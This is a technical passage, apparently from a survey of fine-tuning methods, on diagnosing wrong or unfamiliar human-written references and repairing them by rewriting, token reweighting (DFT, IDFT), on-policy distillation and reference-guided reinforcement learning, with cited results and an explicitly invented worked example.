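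Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled as personal attacks or not. They kept only the 150 workers who agreed most with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed least, so reliability varied more than it would in most datasets. With one label per comment, a 250-million-parameter Flan-T5 model trained with the method reached 92.4% accuracy, versus 84.7% with standard SFT. With all the labels, the method reached 93.5%. Training on majority votes gave 84.9%, and using labels from the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's error rates before the model is trained, gave 91.6%. On a dataset labelled by similarly reliable trained raters, expertise values made almost no difference.

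In simulations with three to five options per question, the method estimated expertise at between 0.81 and 0.99 for annotators whose true expertise was 0.9, and between 0.00 and 0.26 for those whose true expertise was 0.1. With only two options, the estimates for the reliable annotators fell to between 0.28 and 0.44, although their ranking was still correct. The method needs a fixed set of labels, so it can't score essays or worked solutions. For those, a developer could have an expert check a random sample of each writer's references. Fifty references per writer are enough to identify a very careless writer, but if 10% of the sample is wrong, the standard error of that rate is still about 4 percentage points.

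Annotators who all make the same mistake would look reliable, because the model would learn the mistake and then agree with them. People from outside the original group can help reveal such mistakes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, have two new people repeat part of an annotation task to estimate how many of a model's errors come from ambiguity in the task. They attribute a share $h/(h+m)$ of the model's errors to the task, where $h$ is the rate at which people deviate from the agreed label and $m$ is the rate at which the model does. If $h$ is 10% and $m$ is 20%, the share is a third. The formula is only a rough guide, since it attributes just half of the errors to the task even when people and the model err equally often.

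The same idea works for human references. If two new writers agree with each other but not with the reference, the reference is probably wrong. If they also disagree with each other, the prompt may have several good answers.

### Examples that models never learn

Another way to find problem references is to fine-tune the model and see which references it still fails to learn. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, did this with ten datasets. They turned each reference into a multiple-choice question with the reference as the correct option, and asked the fine-tuned model each question five times. A reference counted as unlearned if the model never chose it in the five attempts. On average, 15.3% of the references were unlearned.

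This probably underestimates the problem. With four options, a model that guessed at random each time would choose the reference at least once in 76% of cases. Recognising a reference among alternatives is also easier than producing it.

The researchers then ran a series of tests to assign causes.

| Cause | How they identify it | Share of unlearned references |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The starting model can't answer the question, even over repeated samples | 18.7% |
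| Conflict with the model's knowledge | The starting model is confident of a different answer | 13.2% |
| Conflict within the dataset | Similar prompts have contradictory references, or another model judges a reference wrong | 14.1% |
| Forgetting earlier data | Results on a dataset depend on whether it comes early or late in training | 17.4% |
| Too little training | Further epochs improve the results | 14.6% |

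The shares add up to 78%, so more than a fifth of the unlearned references have no assigned cause. The researchers supported their diagnoses by applying a separate remedy for each cause. On medical questions, training for 10 epochs instead of 2 raised the share of learned references only from 65.3% to 66.8%. Further pretraining on background documents before SFT raised it to 82.1%, which is good evidence that missing knowledge was the main obstacle to learning the medical references.

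When the starting model confidently contradicts a reference, Xue and colleagues assume that the model is wrong, which is the opposite bias to that of methods that let a model overrule people. They would therefore count a reference error that the model could have corrected as a conflict with the model's knowledge. The 14.1% is not an error rate, because it also includes pairs of valid answers that contradict each other. The table also leaves out any wrong reference that the model has learned perfectly.

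### A combined diagnosis

Several measurements together can usually separate wrong references from unfamiliar ones, but no single one can. The table below combines the tests from this and earlier sections. The paraphrase restates the reference's content in wording closer to the model's own. "Samples" are the starting model's repeated answers, which are compared with the reference's answer. This comparison measures the model's mastery only if the reference is correct.

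| Completion test | Samples | Distance before and after paraphrase | Independent check | New annotators | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recites the reference | Usually match | Very low, then higher | Correct | Agree with it | Memorised |
| Doesn't recite it | Usually match | Low, stays low | Correct | Agree with it | Already easy for the model |
| Doesn't recite it | Usually match | High, then low | Correct | Agree with it | Unfamiliar wording |
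| Doesn't recite it | Sometimes match | Any | Correct | Agree with it | Half-known content |
| Doesn't recite it | Never match, and vary | High, stays high | Correct | Agree with it | Unknown fact or method |
| Doesn't recite it | Never match, but agree with each other | High at the answer, stays high | Correct | Agree with it | Consistent error by the model |
| Doesn't recite it | Rarely or never match | Often high only at the error | Wrong | Agree on another answer | Wrong reference |
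| Doesn't recite it | Vary | Any | Several answers defensible | Disagree with each other | Ambiguous prompt |

A model can memorise a wrong reference, so memorised references need spot checks too. The developer should compare the answers before and after paraphrasing, because the paraphrasing model may silently correct an error. The first three tests need only computing time and can cover the whole dataset. Human checks cost more, so the developer has to choose which references to check.

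Here is how the procedure might work on an invented set of 1,000 factual questions with human-written references. Five writers each contributed 200.

| Result of the automatic tests (invented) | References | Result of the human checks (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Model recites the reference | 80 | 20 checked, none wrong |
| Samples usually match, low distance | 350 | 35 checked, 1 wrong |
| Samples usually match, high distance | 150 | 15 checked, none wrong |
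| Samples sometimes match | 240 | 60 checked, 3 wrong |
| Samples never match but agree with each other | 90 | All checked: 50 wrong, 30 correct, 10 ambiguous |
| Samples never match, and vary | 90 | All checked: 20 wrong, 55 correct, 15 ambiguous |

Paraphrasing brings 130 of the 150 distant references close to the model's own output, so those 130 were distant because of their wording. The other 20 stay distant because they include technical details beyond the answer, and the developer should check those details separately.

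Of the 180 references that none of the model's samples matched, people found 70 to be wrong and 85 to be correct. A filter that removed every reference the model failed to match would have deleted those 85 correct ones. Substituting the model's answer wherever it consistently contradicted the reference would have corrected at most 50 references, but it would also have made 30 correct ones wrong and replaced 10 defensible ones.

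Scaling up the random checks gives about 12 wrong references among the 240 that the samples sometimes match (three errors in 60 checked) and about 10 among the 350 easy ones (one in 35). The whole set would then have about 92 errors, and the full check of the unmatched references found three-quarters of them. These estimates are very uncertain because the random checks were small. One error in 35 is compatible with anything from almost none to about 50 among the 350.

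Suppose also that one writer produced 40 of the 70 errors found, when an even spread would be 14 per writer. The developer should check the rest of that writer's references, including those that match the model's answers, because the writer may be repeating a misunderstanding that also appears in those answers.

### Matched training runs

A diagnosis predicts which change to the references would improve the model, and training can test that prediction. The developer fine-tunes copies of the same starting model on three versions of the dataset:

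- the original references
- paraphrased references, with new wording but the same errors
- corrected references, with the errors fixed and the writer's wording otherwise unchanged

The prompts, amount of training and settings stay the same, and each version needs several runs with different random seeds. If only the paraphrased version does better, the wording was the larger problem, and if only the corrected version does better, the errors were the larger problem. A fourth version with both changes would show whether the gains add up.

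The SWE-Gym study is a good model for such a test. Zhang and colleagues compared 512 original tasks with 512 audited ones of similar difficulty, using three seeds for each. Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two sets of new tasks from other software projects. Replacing only the tasks that the model never solved gave no such gain, although most of them were faulty. Those tasks had provided almost no training signal, because reinforcement learning needs some attempts to succeed and others to fail. SFT lacks this protection against faulty data, because a wrong reference that the model never matches still produces a large gradient.

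Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired description, so the study mainly tested replacing faulty tasks. Comparing corrected and original references for the same prompts would better isolate the effect of correction.

The effect of correcting a small share of the references is hard to detect. In the invented dataset, correcting 70 references changes 7% of the training data. With 1,000 test questions and an accuracy around 60%, two independent results can differ by about 4 points by chance alone. Testing every version on the same questions and averaging over seeds both narrow that margin. The developer can also run a smaller comparison on the 180 references that the samples never matched, where the corrections make up almost two-fifths of the data.

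The test must use questions that the model can't have seen, ideally ones written after its release. Otherwise the version that best revives memorised answers could score highest. The answer key also needs an independent check, because writers who misunderstood a topic in the training set may have made the same mistake in the test.

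## Rewriting, reweighting and replacing references

A developer can delete a poor reference, but then the model can't learn anything from it. The alternatives are to have the model rewrite the reference, to give less weight to its improbable tokens, to train on the model's own output instead, or to use the reference as a hint for producing that output or as a check on it. Nearly all these methods assume that the reference is correct, and some make errors harder to find.

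### Rewriting in the model's own words

Paraphrases by a stronger model often make better training data than the human originals. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had the model they were about to train do the rewriting. Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), changes the references, unlike the self-distillation penalty of Kaplan and colleagues, which changes the loss:

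1. Show the model the prompt and the reference, and ask it to write its own response using the reference as a guide.
2. If the task has a final answer, compare the rewrite's answer with the reference's. Keep the rewrite if they match and the original if they don't.
3. Fine-tune on the resulting set, with only the prompt as input.

One of their tests used GSM8K's human-written solutions to train Llama-2-7b-chat.

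| Test | Before training | Human solutions | Rewritten solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, % correct | 29.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| HumanEval (programming), % correct | 13.4 | 12.2 | 14.6 |
| AlpacaEval, % of responses preferred to an older model's | 66.0 | 23.4 | 66.7 |
| Safe responses to jailbreak attempts, % | 88.9 | 54.8 | 65.6 |

Training on the human solutions cut the AlpacaEval score by almost two-thirds, perhaps because the model began to answer everything in the terse style of a school solution. Rewriting prevented all of that drop but only about a third of the loss in safety. The programming scores are weaker evidence, since HumanEval has 164 problems and the gap between 12.2% and 14.6% amounts to four problems.

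The check in step 2 preserves errors in the references. Suppose the reference for the cookie problem gives 5 instead of 6. If the model corrects this in its rewrite, the answers no longer match, and the developer restores the wrong reference. If the model repeats the 5, the rewrite passes, and the error now appears in wording that the model assigns a high probability, so a search for high-loss references would be less likely to find it. Tasks without a final answer can't be checked this way at all.

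*Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the reference only when the model fails to solve the problem without it. Its data rewriting method first samples ten solutions from the model and keeps a correct one at random. If none is correct, it shows the model the reference, asks it to solve the problem in its own way, samples ten more solutions and again keeps a correct one. If none of those is correct either, the reference stays in the training data.

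Of about 48,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public mathematics collection, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 60% unaided and another 24% with guidance. The other 16% (7,634 problems) kept their original references. After SFT on this mixture, the model averaged 30.3% on five mathematics tests, compared with 23.2% after SFT on the original references and 21.7% before training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT on the original references lowered the average from 15.4% to 11.4%, while SFT on the mixture raised it to 19.1%.

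Most of that training set consists of the model's own solutions, not rewrites. The guided rewrites stay fairly close to the references. On the problems Qwen solved unaided, its own solutions had an average total log-probability of −83, compared with −184 for the references. On the problems that needed guidance, the rewrites averaged −259 and the references −281. These totals depend on length as well as wording, but they suggest that rewriting closes much less of the gap on hard problems.

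Wrong references would tend to collect among the 7,634 that the method kept. A correct solution can't match a wrong answer, so the model tries the problem again with guidance, and if it still doesn't reproduce the error, the method keeps the original reference. Unsolved tasks in SWE-Gym were often faulty for the same reason. A developer using this method should check the remaining references before training on them.

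Hinted Decoding, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduce in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, tries to make rewrites closer to the model's own output by mixing two predictions at every token. One, $p_I$, comes from the model when it can see the reference and has instructions to imitate its own style. The other, $p_m$, comes from the same model when it sees only the question. Up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1,

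$$\log p_{\text{fused}} = (1-\lambda)\log p_I + \lambda \log p_m, \qquad \lambda = \min(\beta H_I,\, 1)$$

where $H_I$ is the entropy of $p_I$ and $\beta$ is a setting. With $\beta = 3$, an entropy of 0.02 gives $\lambda = 0.06$, so the prediction that uses the reference dominates. An entropy of 0.4 gives $\lambda = 1$, and the model chooses the token as if it had never seen the reference. The idea is that the reference should determine the decisive numbers and steps, while the model picks the wording.

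After the reasoning, the model writes the final answer without access to the reference. Flawed reasoning then usually leads to a wrong answer, which a filter can remove. If the model had access to the reference at this point, it could give the right answer after reasoning that doesn't support it.

The researchers applied this only to problems the model got wrong on its first attempt, and used the model's own solutions for the rest. The references came from DeepSeek-R1, not from people. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

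| Training data | Competition mathematics, % | General reasoning, % | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 61.8 | 0 |
| Original references | 30.1 | 59.9 | 33 |
| Own solutions plus ordinary rewrites | 35.1 | 60.3 | 116 |
| Own solutions plus Hinted Decoding | 36.6 | 60.3 | 140 |

Training only on the model's correct first attempts gave 33.9% on competition mathematics, so Hinted Decoding added 2.75 points (the paper reports 2.95). Hinted Decoding took about four times as much compute as SFT on the original references and barely reduced the decline in general reasoning. Replacing the entropy rule with a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 gave 33.2% to 34.0%, no real improvement over training on the correct first attempts alone. The preprint says the full framework surpasses well-known offline reinforcement learning methods, while the abstract of the conference version says it is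 on par with them.

### Reweighting improbable tokens

Changing the loss avoids the cost of generating text. The best-known proposal of this kind starts by writing SFT as a form of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the update for a prompt $x$ averages over the model's own responses, each weighted by its reward $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

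SFT moves the parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the reference. To turn this into an average over the model's responses, multiply and divide by $p_\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

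SFT's gradient therefore matches that of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference exactly and 0 for anything else, multiplied by a weight of $1/p_\theta$. Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) that this weight makes the gradient excessively large when the reference is improbable. This overstates the problem, because the weight only cancels the rarity with which the model would sample the reference. A model that gives a response a probability of one in a million would sample it about once in a million attempts, and the gradient on a logit can't exceed 1 even with the weight. But the weight explains why SFT pushes the model strongly towards text that reinforcement learning would almost never sample.

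Their correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability:

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the reference token at position $t$, and sg means that training treats the factor as a constant. Since $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, DFT raises the sum of the reference tokens' probabilities, while SFT raises the sum of their logarithms. DFT's push on a reference token's logit is $p(1-p)$, while SFT's is $1-p$. For the three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.3 and 0.001, DFT's push is 0.01, 0.21 and 0.001.

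Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions. Its average on five mathematics tests rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. They scored responses sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities. This probably favours DFT, which concentrates probability on likely tokens, so the gap might be smaller with greedy decoding. They also used the same learning rate for both losses on each model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues objected that weighting the loss changes the effective step size, and they tuned the learning rate separately for each method. In their experiment on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, DFT lowered Qwen2.5-7B's competition score from 22.1% to 17.1%, while SFT raised it to 23.9%.

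Their own loss, In-Distribution Fine-Tuning (IDFT), also takes into account how uncertain the model is. It uses their distance score, $\varphi_t = \log p_t + H_t$, to give each token a weight of

$$p_t^{\gamma_t}, \qquad \gamma_t = e^{-\varphi_t}$$

A typical token has $\varphi_t = 0$ and so gets the same weight as in DFT, while an unusually improbable one gets much less. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) examines focal loss, which comes from computer vision and works the other way. It shrinks the gradient on tokens that the model already predicts well, so that rare patterns in the references count for more. This table compares the factor by which each method multiplies the standard gradient, treating the DFT and IDFT weights as fixed during each update.

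| Model's prediction | Probability of reference token | DFT | IDFT | Focal loss (exponent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of the reference token | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| Spread evenly over 20 tokens | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Gives another token 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Gives another token 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | almost 0 | 1.07 |

The IDFT formula gives the last row a weight too small to have any effect, unless the developer limits how negative $\varphi_t$ can become, as the paper suggests. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning also suppresses the last row but would keep the second at full weight.

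IDFT helped less consistently on rewritten data. Combined with Hinted Decoding, it raised the base model's competition score to 27.4%, from 25.5% with the standard loss, but slightly lowered the scores of an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model.

Giving improbable tokens less weight also means the model learns new material more slowly. Suppose training adjusts only the reference token's logit, in small steps. Raising the token's probability from 0.3 to 0.5 takes about 2.5 times as much training with DFT as with SFT. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 128 times as much, because DFT hardly changes the logit until the token is fairly probable.

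Wu and colleagues found that DFT failed, as expected, on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users. It lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 30.1%, while SFT raised it to 36.6%. They advise using standard SFT to teach facts and warn that DFT may also be poorly suited to hard or unusual examples.

Removing improbable tokens outright can similarly lower accuracy, even in mathematics. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on tokens with $\varphi_t$ above −1, it averaged 55.7% on six tests. Including tokens down to −5 raised this to 59.1%, but including those down to −10 lowered it to 52.5%. A single test accounts for more than half of that last drop, so the best threshold is uncertain. Still, the gain from extending the threshold to −5 suggests that moderately surprising tokens are worth training on.

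### Training on the model's own output

If distance were the only problem, a developer could replace every reference with a sample from the model. But unselected samples from the model teach it nothing on average. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

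The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum can't change. The model continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" 44% of the time. When it samples "all", training raises the logit of "all" by 0.56. In the other 56% of cases, training lowers it by 0.44. The average change is $0.44 \times 0.56 - 0.56 \times 0.44 = 0$.

This result holds only for fresh samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. It fails when the sampling settings favour likely tokens, because those tokens then get extra weight. Even when it holds, any one batch pushes the model in a random direction, which is how Thinking Machines explains the damage from training on a model's own samples.

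Any useful signal must therefore come from selecting among the samples or from a teacher that scores them. Suppose the developer keeps only correct responses, and let $P$ be the probability that the model answers correctly. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ correct}\big] = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{y \text{ correct}} \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \log P$$

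Training on selected samples therefore raises the chance of a correct answer. If "all" and "the" are both acceptable continuations, $P$ is 0.77, and the average pushes are +0.13 for "all", +0.10 for "the", −0.15 for "your" and −0.08 for "that". SFT on a reference with "all" would instead push "the" down by 0.33.

Wu and colleagues sampled four solutions to each of 100,000 problems from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and kept about 140,000 correct ones. SFT on these gave an average of 24.0%, compared with 18.0% for SFT on the NuminaMath references, though the larger number of samples may explain part of the gain. GRPO, which keeps drawing fresh samples and also trains on incorrect ones, reached 32.0%. Keeping only correct samples provides no training data for problems the model never solves, which is where references are most needed.

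On-policy distillation uses a teacher instead. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response, and a stronger model computes the probability it would have given each token. If $q$ is the teacher's distribution, each sampled token gets a reward of

$$\log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and the teacher gives it 0.10, the reward for sampling "all" is −1.48. If the student gives "the" 0.33 and the teacher gives it 0.80, the reward for sampling "the" is +0.89. On average, these updates reduce the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher at each position. If the teacher and student are identical, every reward is zero.

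According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), most implementations score only the sampled token, since comparing the two models over the whole vocabulary takes much more computation. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with several teachers, in which each prompt goes to the teacher that specialises in its subject.

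The method's main attraction is that it needs less compute. In *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, McKay reports that the company matched the results of reinforcement learning with roughly 10% of the compute. The method gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole response.

A good teacher isn't always available. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that a higher score is not enough, because the teacher must also reason in a way compatible with the student's and offer something the student hasn't already seen in training. One way to do without a stronger model is to use the student as its own teacher and show it the reference solution. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Qwen3-4B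 as a baseline for its own method. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 12 attempts rose from 38.7% to 42.7%, compared with 64.0% for GRPO.

### Loss of diversity

Selecting correct answers can narrow a model's output even if the filter accepts every good answer. In the example above, the push on each acceptable word is $p(1-P)/P$, where $p$ is its current probability. The more likely word gets a larger push, so "all" becomes more probable relative to "the" although both pass the filter. Repeated rounds of selection could make the less common answer rare.

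In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) varied the loss and the source of the training text separately. They attribute the lower entropy of on-policy distillation to the reverse KL divergence rather than to on-policy sampling. They also prove that a student trained to an optimum of the forward KL has a higher average entropy than its teacher, by exactly the KL divergence that remains between them. SFT is the special case in which the writers are the teacher, so at such an optimum the model's average entropy on the training text equals its training loss.

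Despite that result, SFT can make output less varied. If a model memorises the one reference it has for each prompt, its training loss and its entropy on that text both approach zero. Klypa and Cherednichenko find across several model families that output becomes less varied after SFT. They attribute this to the model neglecting rare patterns in the references and losing what it learned in pretraining.

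*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) adds the forward KL at positions where the teacher is uncertain. This raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.4 percentage points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 5.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with ordinary on-policy distillation. Scoring only the sampled token may add to the problem, since *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) describes that estimate as noisy and liable to make entropy collapse early.

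### References as rewards and hints

A reference can also guide training without being the text the model learns to write. For an answer that a program can check, the developer rewards the model's own attempts when they match it. Free-form answers are harder, because a simple program rejects correct answers in unexpected wording. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the model's own probabilities instead:

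1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. The developer replaces the answer with the reference answer and computes the average probability of its tokens, given the reasoning.
3. The developer computes the same average without the reasoning and subtracts it.
4. The result, limited to the range from 0 to 1, is the reward for the whole response.

The reward is therefore high if the reasoning makes the reference answer more probable. Averaging the token probabilities makes the reward less sensitive to a single unlikely word than multiplying them would. If the first token's probability changes from 0.01 to 0.05 while the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product becomes five times as large, but the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. On TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics questions, the score was 55.4% with the average-based reward and 33.5% with the product-based one.

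Training on 77,000 questions outside mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four general reasoning tests from 44.9% to 56.1%. Training with a reward from a rule-based checker reached 54.7%, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning in general. The method scored 1.4 points higher without needing a checker, which is the main reason the result is useful.

Yu and colleagues didn't test wrong references, but with a wrong reference, the formula can reward mistakes. Suppose the reference answer to the cookie problem is 5, which is wrong, and the model gives "5" a probability of 0.10 without reasoning. Correct reasoning might lower this to 0.01, and the reward would be 0. Reasoning with a mistake that leads to 5 might raise it to 0.95, for a reward of 0.85, so reinforcement learning would teach the model to make that mistake.

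The harm from a wrong reference depends on how often the model makes the same mistake. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight responses reach the correct answer, 6, and get a reward of 0, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the wrong reference. If one response reaches the reference's 5, it gets a relative score of +2.65, and the seven correct responses get −0.38 each. A random typing error in a reference will rarely match anything the model writes, but a misconception common to the writer and the model often will, so the reward reinforces it.

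A longer hint helps with problems that the model can't solve. Wang and colleagues give the model the opening of a reference solution, called a prefix, and let it write the rest. A long prefix makes success more likely but leaves more text that the model wouldn't have written. They measure the trade-off by comparing the resulting training text with the model's own correct solutions, whose distribution they call $\nu$. If $Q_t$ is the distribution of training text with a prefix of $t$ tokens, then

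$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,\nu) = \log\frac{P}{p_\theta(y^*)} - d_t S_t + (1-d_t)\log(1-d_t)$$

The first term is the distance for training on the reference itself. $S_t$ is the loss on the part of the reference that the prefix leaves out, and $d_t$ is the probability that the model completes the prefix with a different correct solution. The last term lies between −0.37 and 0, so the best prefix roughly maximises $d_t S_t$.

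Suppose a reference has a total loss of 100. If a prefix leaves out 25 of that loss and succeeds 44% of the time, the product of the omitted loss and the success rate is 11. A shorter prefix that leaves out 50 and succeeds 24% of the time gives 12, so it is slightly better although it fails more often. These success rates are close to those the researchers measured late in training with Qwen3-8B.

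The method, Adaptive Reference Guidance, learns which prefix lengths work best across questions. It applies only to questions where all eight of the model's attempts fail, and inserts the reference itself if no continuation succeeds. The references were model-written solutions from the DeepMath collection. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on five competitions.

| Training | Solved at least once in 12 attempts, % |
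|---|---|
| None | 38.7 |
| SFT on the references | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 64.0 |
| GRPO, inserting the reference when all attempts fail | 56.7 |
| GRPO with Adaptive Reference Guidance | 67.3 |

The five competitions have 150 problems in total, so the method solved only five more than GRPO. It solved 16 more than inserting the reference directly did. This larger difference is better evidence that how the model receives the reference matters, even when the reference is correct.

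Wrong references would be especially harmful here. If the answer key is wrong, correct attempts count as failures, so faulty questions are more likely to qualify for guidance. Correct continuations also count as failures, so the method falls back on the wrong reference and rewards it as a success. It could therefore train the model strongly towards the error on a question that plain GRPO would have ignored.

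Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. A human-written reference can provide that evidence, but someone has to check it before it is used as a reward.

### Where developers still use human-written responses

Published accounts show more clearly where developers use model output than where they still use human writing. Zucchet and Linderman cite a 2025 report from Google's Gemma team on using distillation to pretrain smaller models, and a 2026 report from DeepSeek on using it to consolidate reasoning in post-training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues say that various companies tried rewriting references in a model's own style in the early years of instruction tuning, but that the practice didn't become widespread because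 the results were unsatisfactory.

Developers rarely document the rest of the process in enough detail to show how many responses people wrote. Klypa and Cherednichenko call the exact development of the Llama 3, Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families largely opaque. Lambert thinks developers still need people in healthcare and law. In these fields, a model is likely to lack facts and a program can't easily check an answer, so selecting from the model's own samples would be a poor substitute.

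### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

Each repair helps with some problems and makes others worse, so the developer should diagnose a reference before choosing one.

| Diagnosis | Suitable repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Remove it, or replace it with a new problem | A reward based on it may reinforce recall |
| Already easy for the model | Remove it if computing time matters | Small loss of variety |
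| Correct but in unfamiliar wording | Rewrite it and check the result | Loses the writer's style, which may be the point |
| Half-known content | Keep it, or train on the model's own correct answers | Less varied output |
| Unknown fact | Use standard SFT, with a penalty for drifting from the earlier model | Some forgetting; DFT and IDFT would suppress the fact |
| Unsolved problem with a sound solution | Use part of the solution as a hint | Rewards errors if the answer key is wrong |
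| Consistent error by the model | Use standard SFT on the reference | DFT and IDFT would preserve the model's error |
| Wrong reference | Correct or delete it first | Every other repair may preserve or hide the error |
| Ambiguous prompt | Clarify it, or collect several references | A single reference used as a reward penalises other good answers |

In the invented set of 1,000 factual questions, the developer would start by correcting the 70 references that people found wrong. The developer could rewrite the 130 that were distant from the model's output only in wording. The 85 correct references that no sample matched should keep the standard loss, since they contain most of the information the model hasn't yet learned. For the 240 that the samples sometimes matched, the developer could train on the model's own correct answers, but should first check more of those references, because a wrong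 reference would select wrong answers for training.
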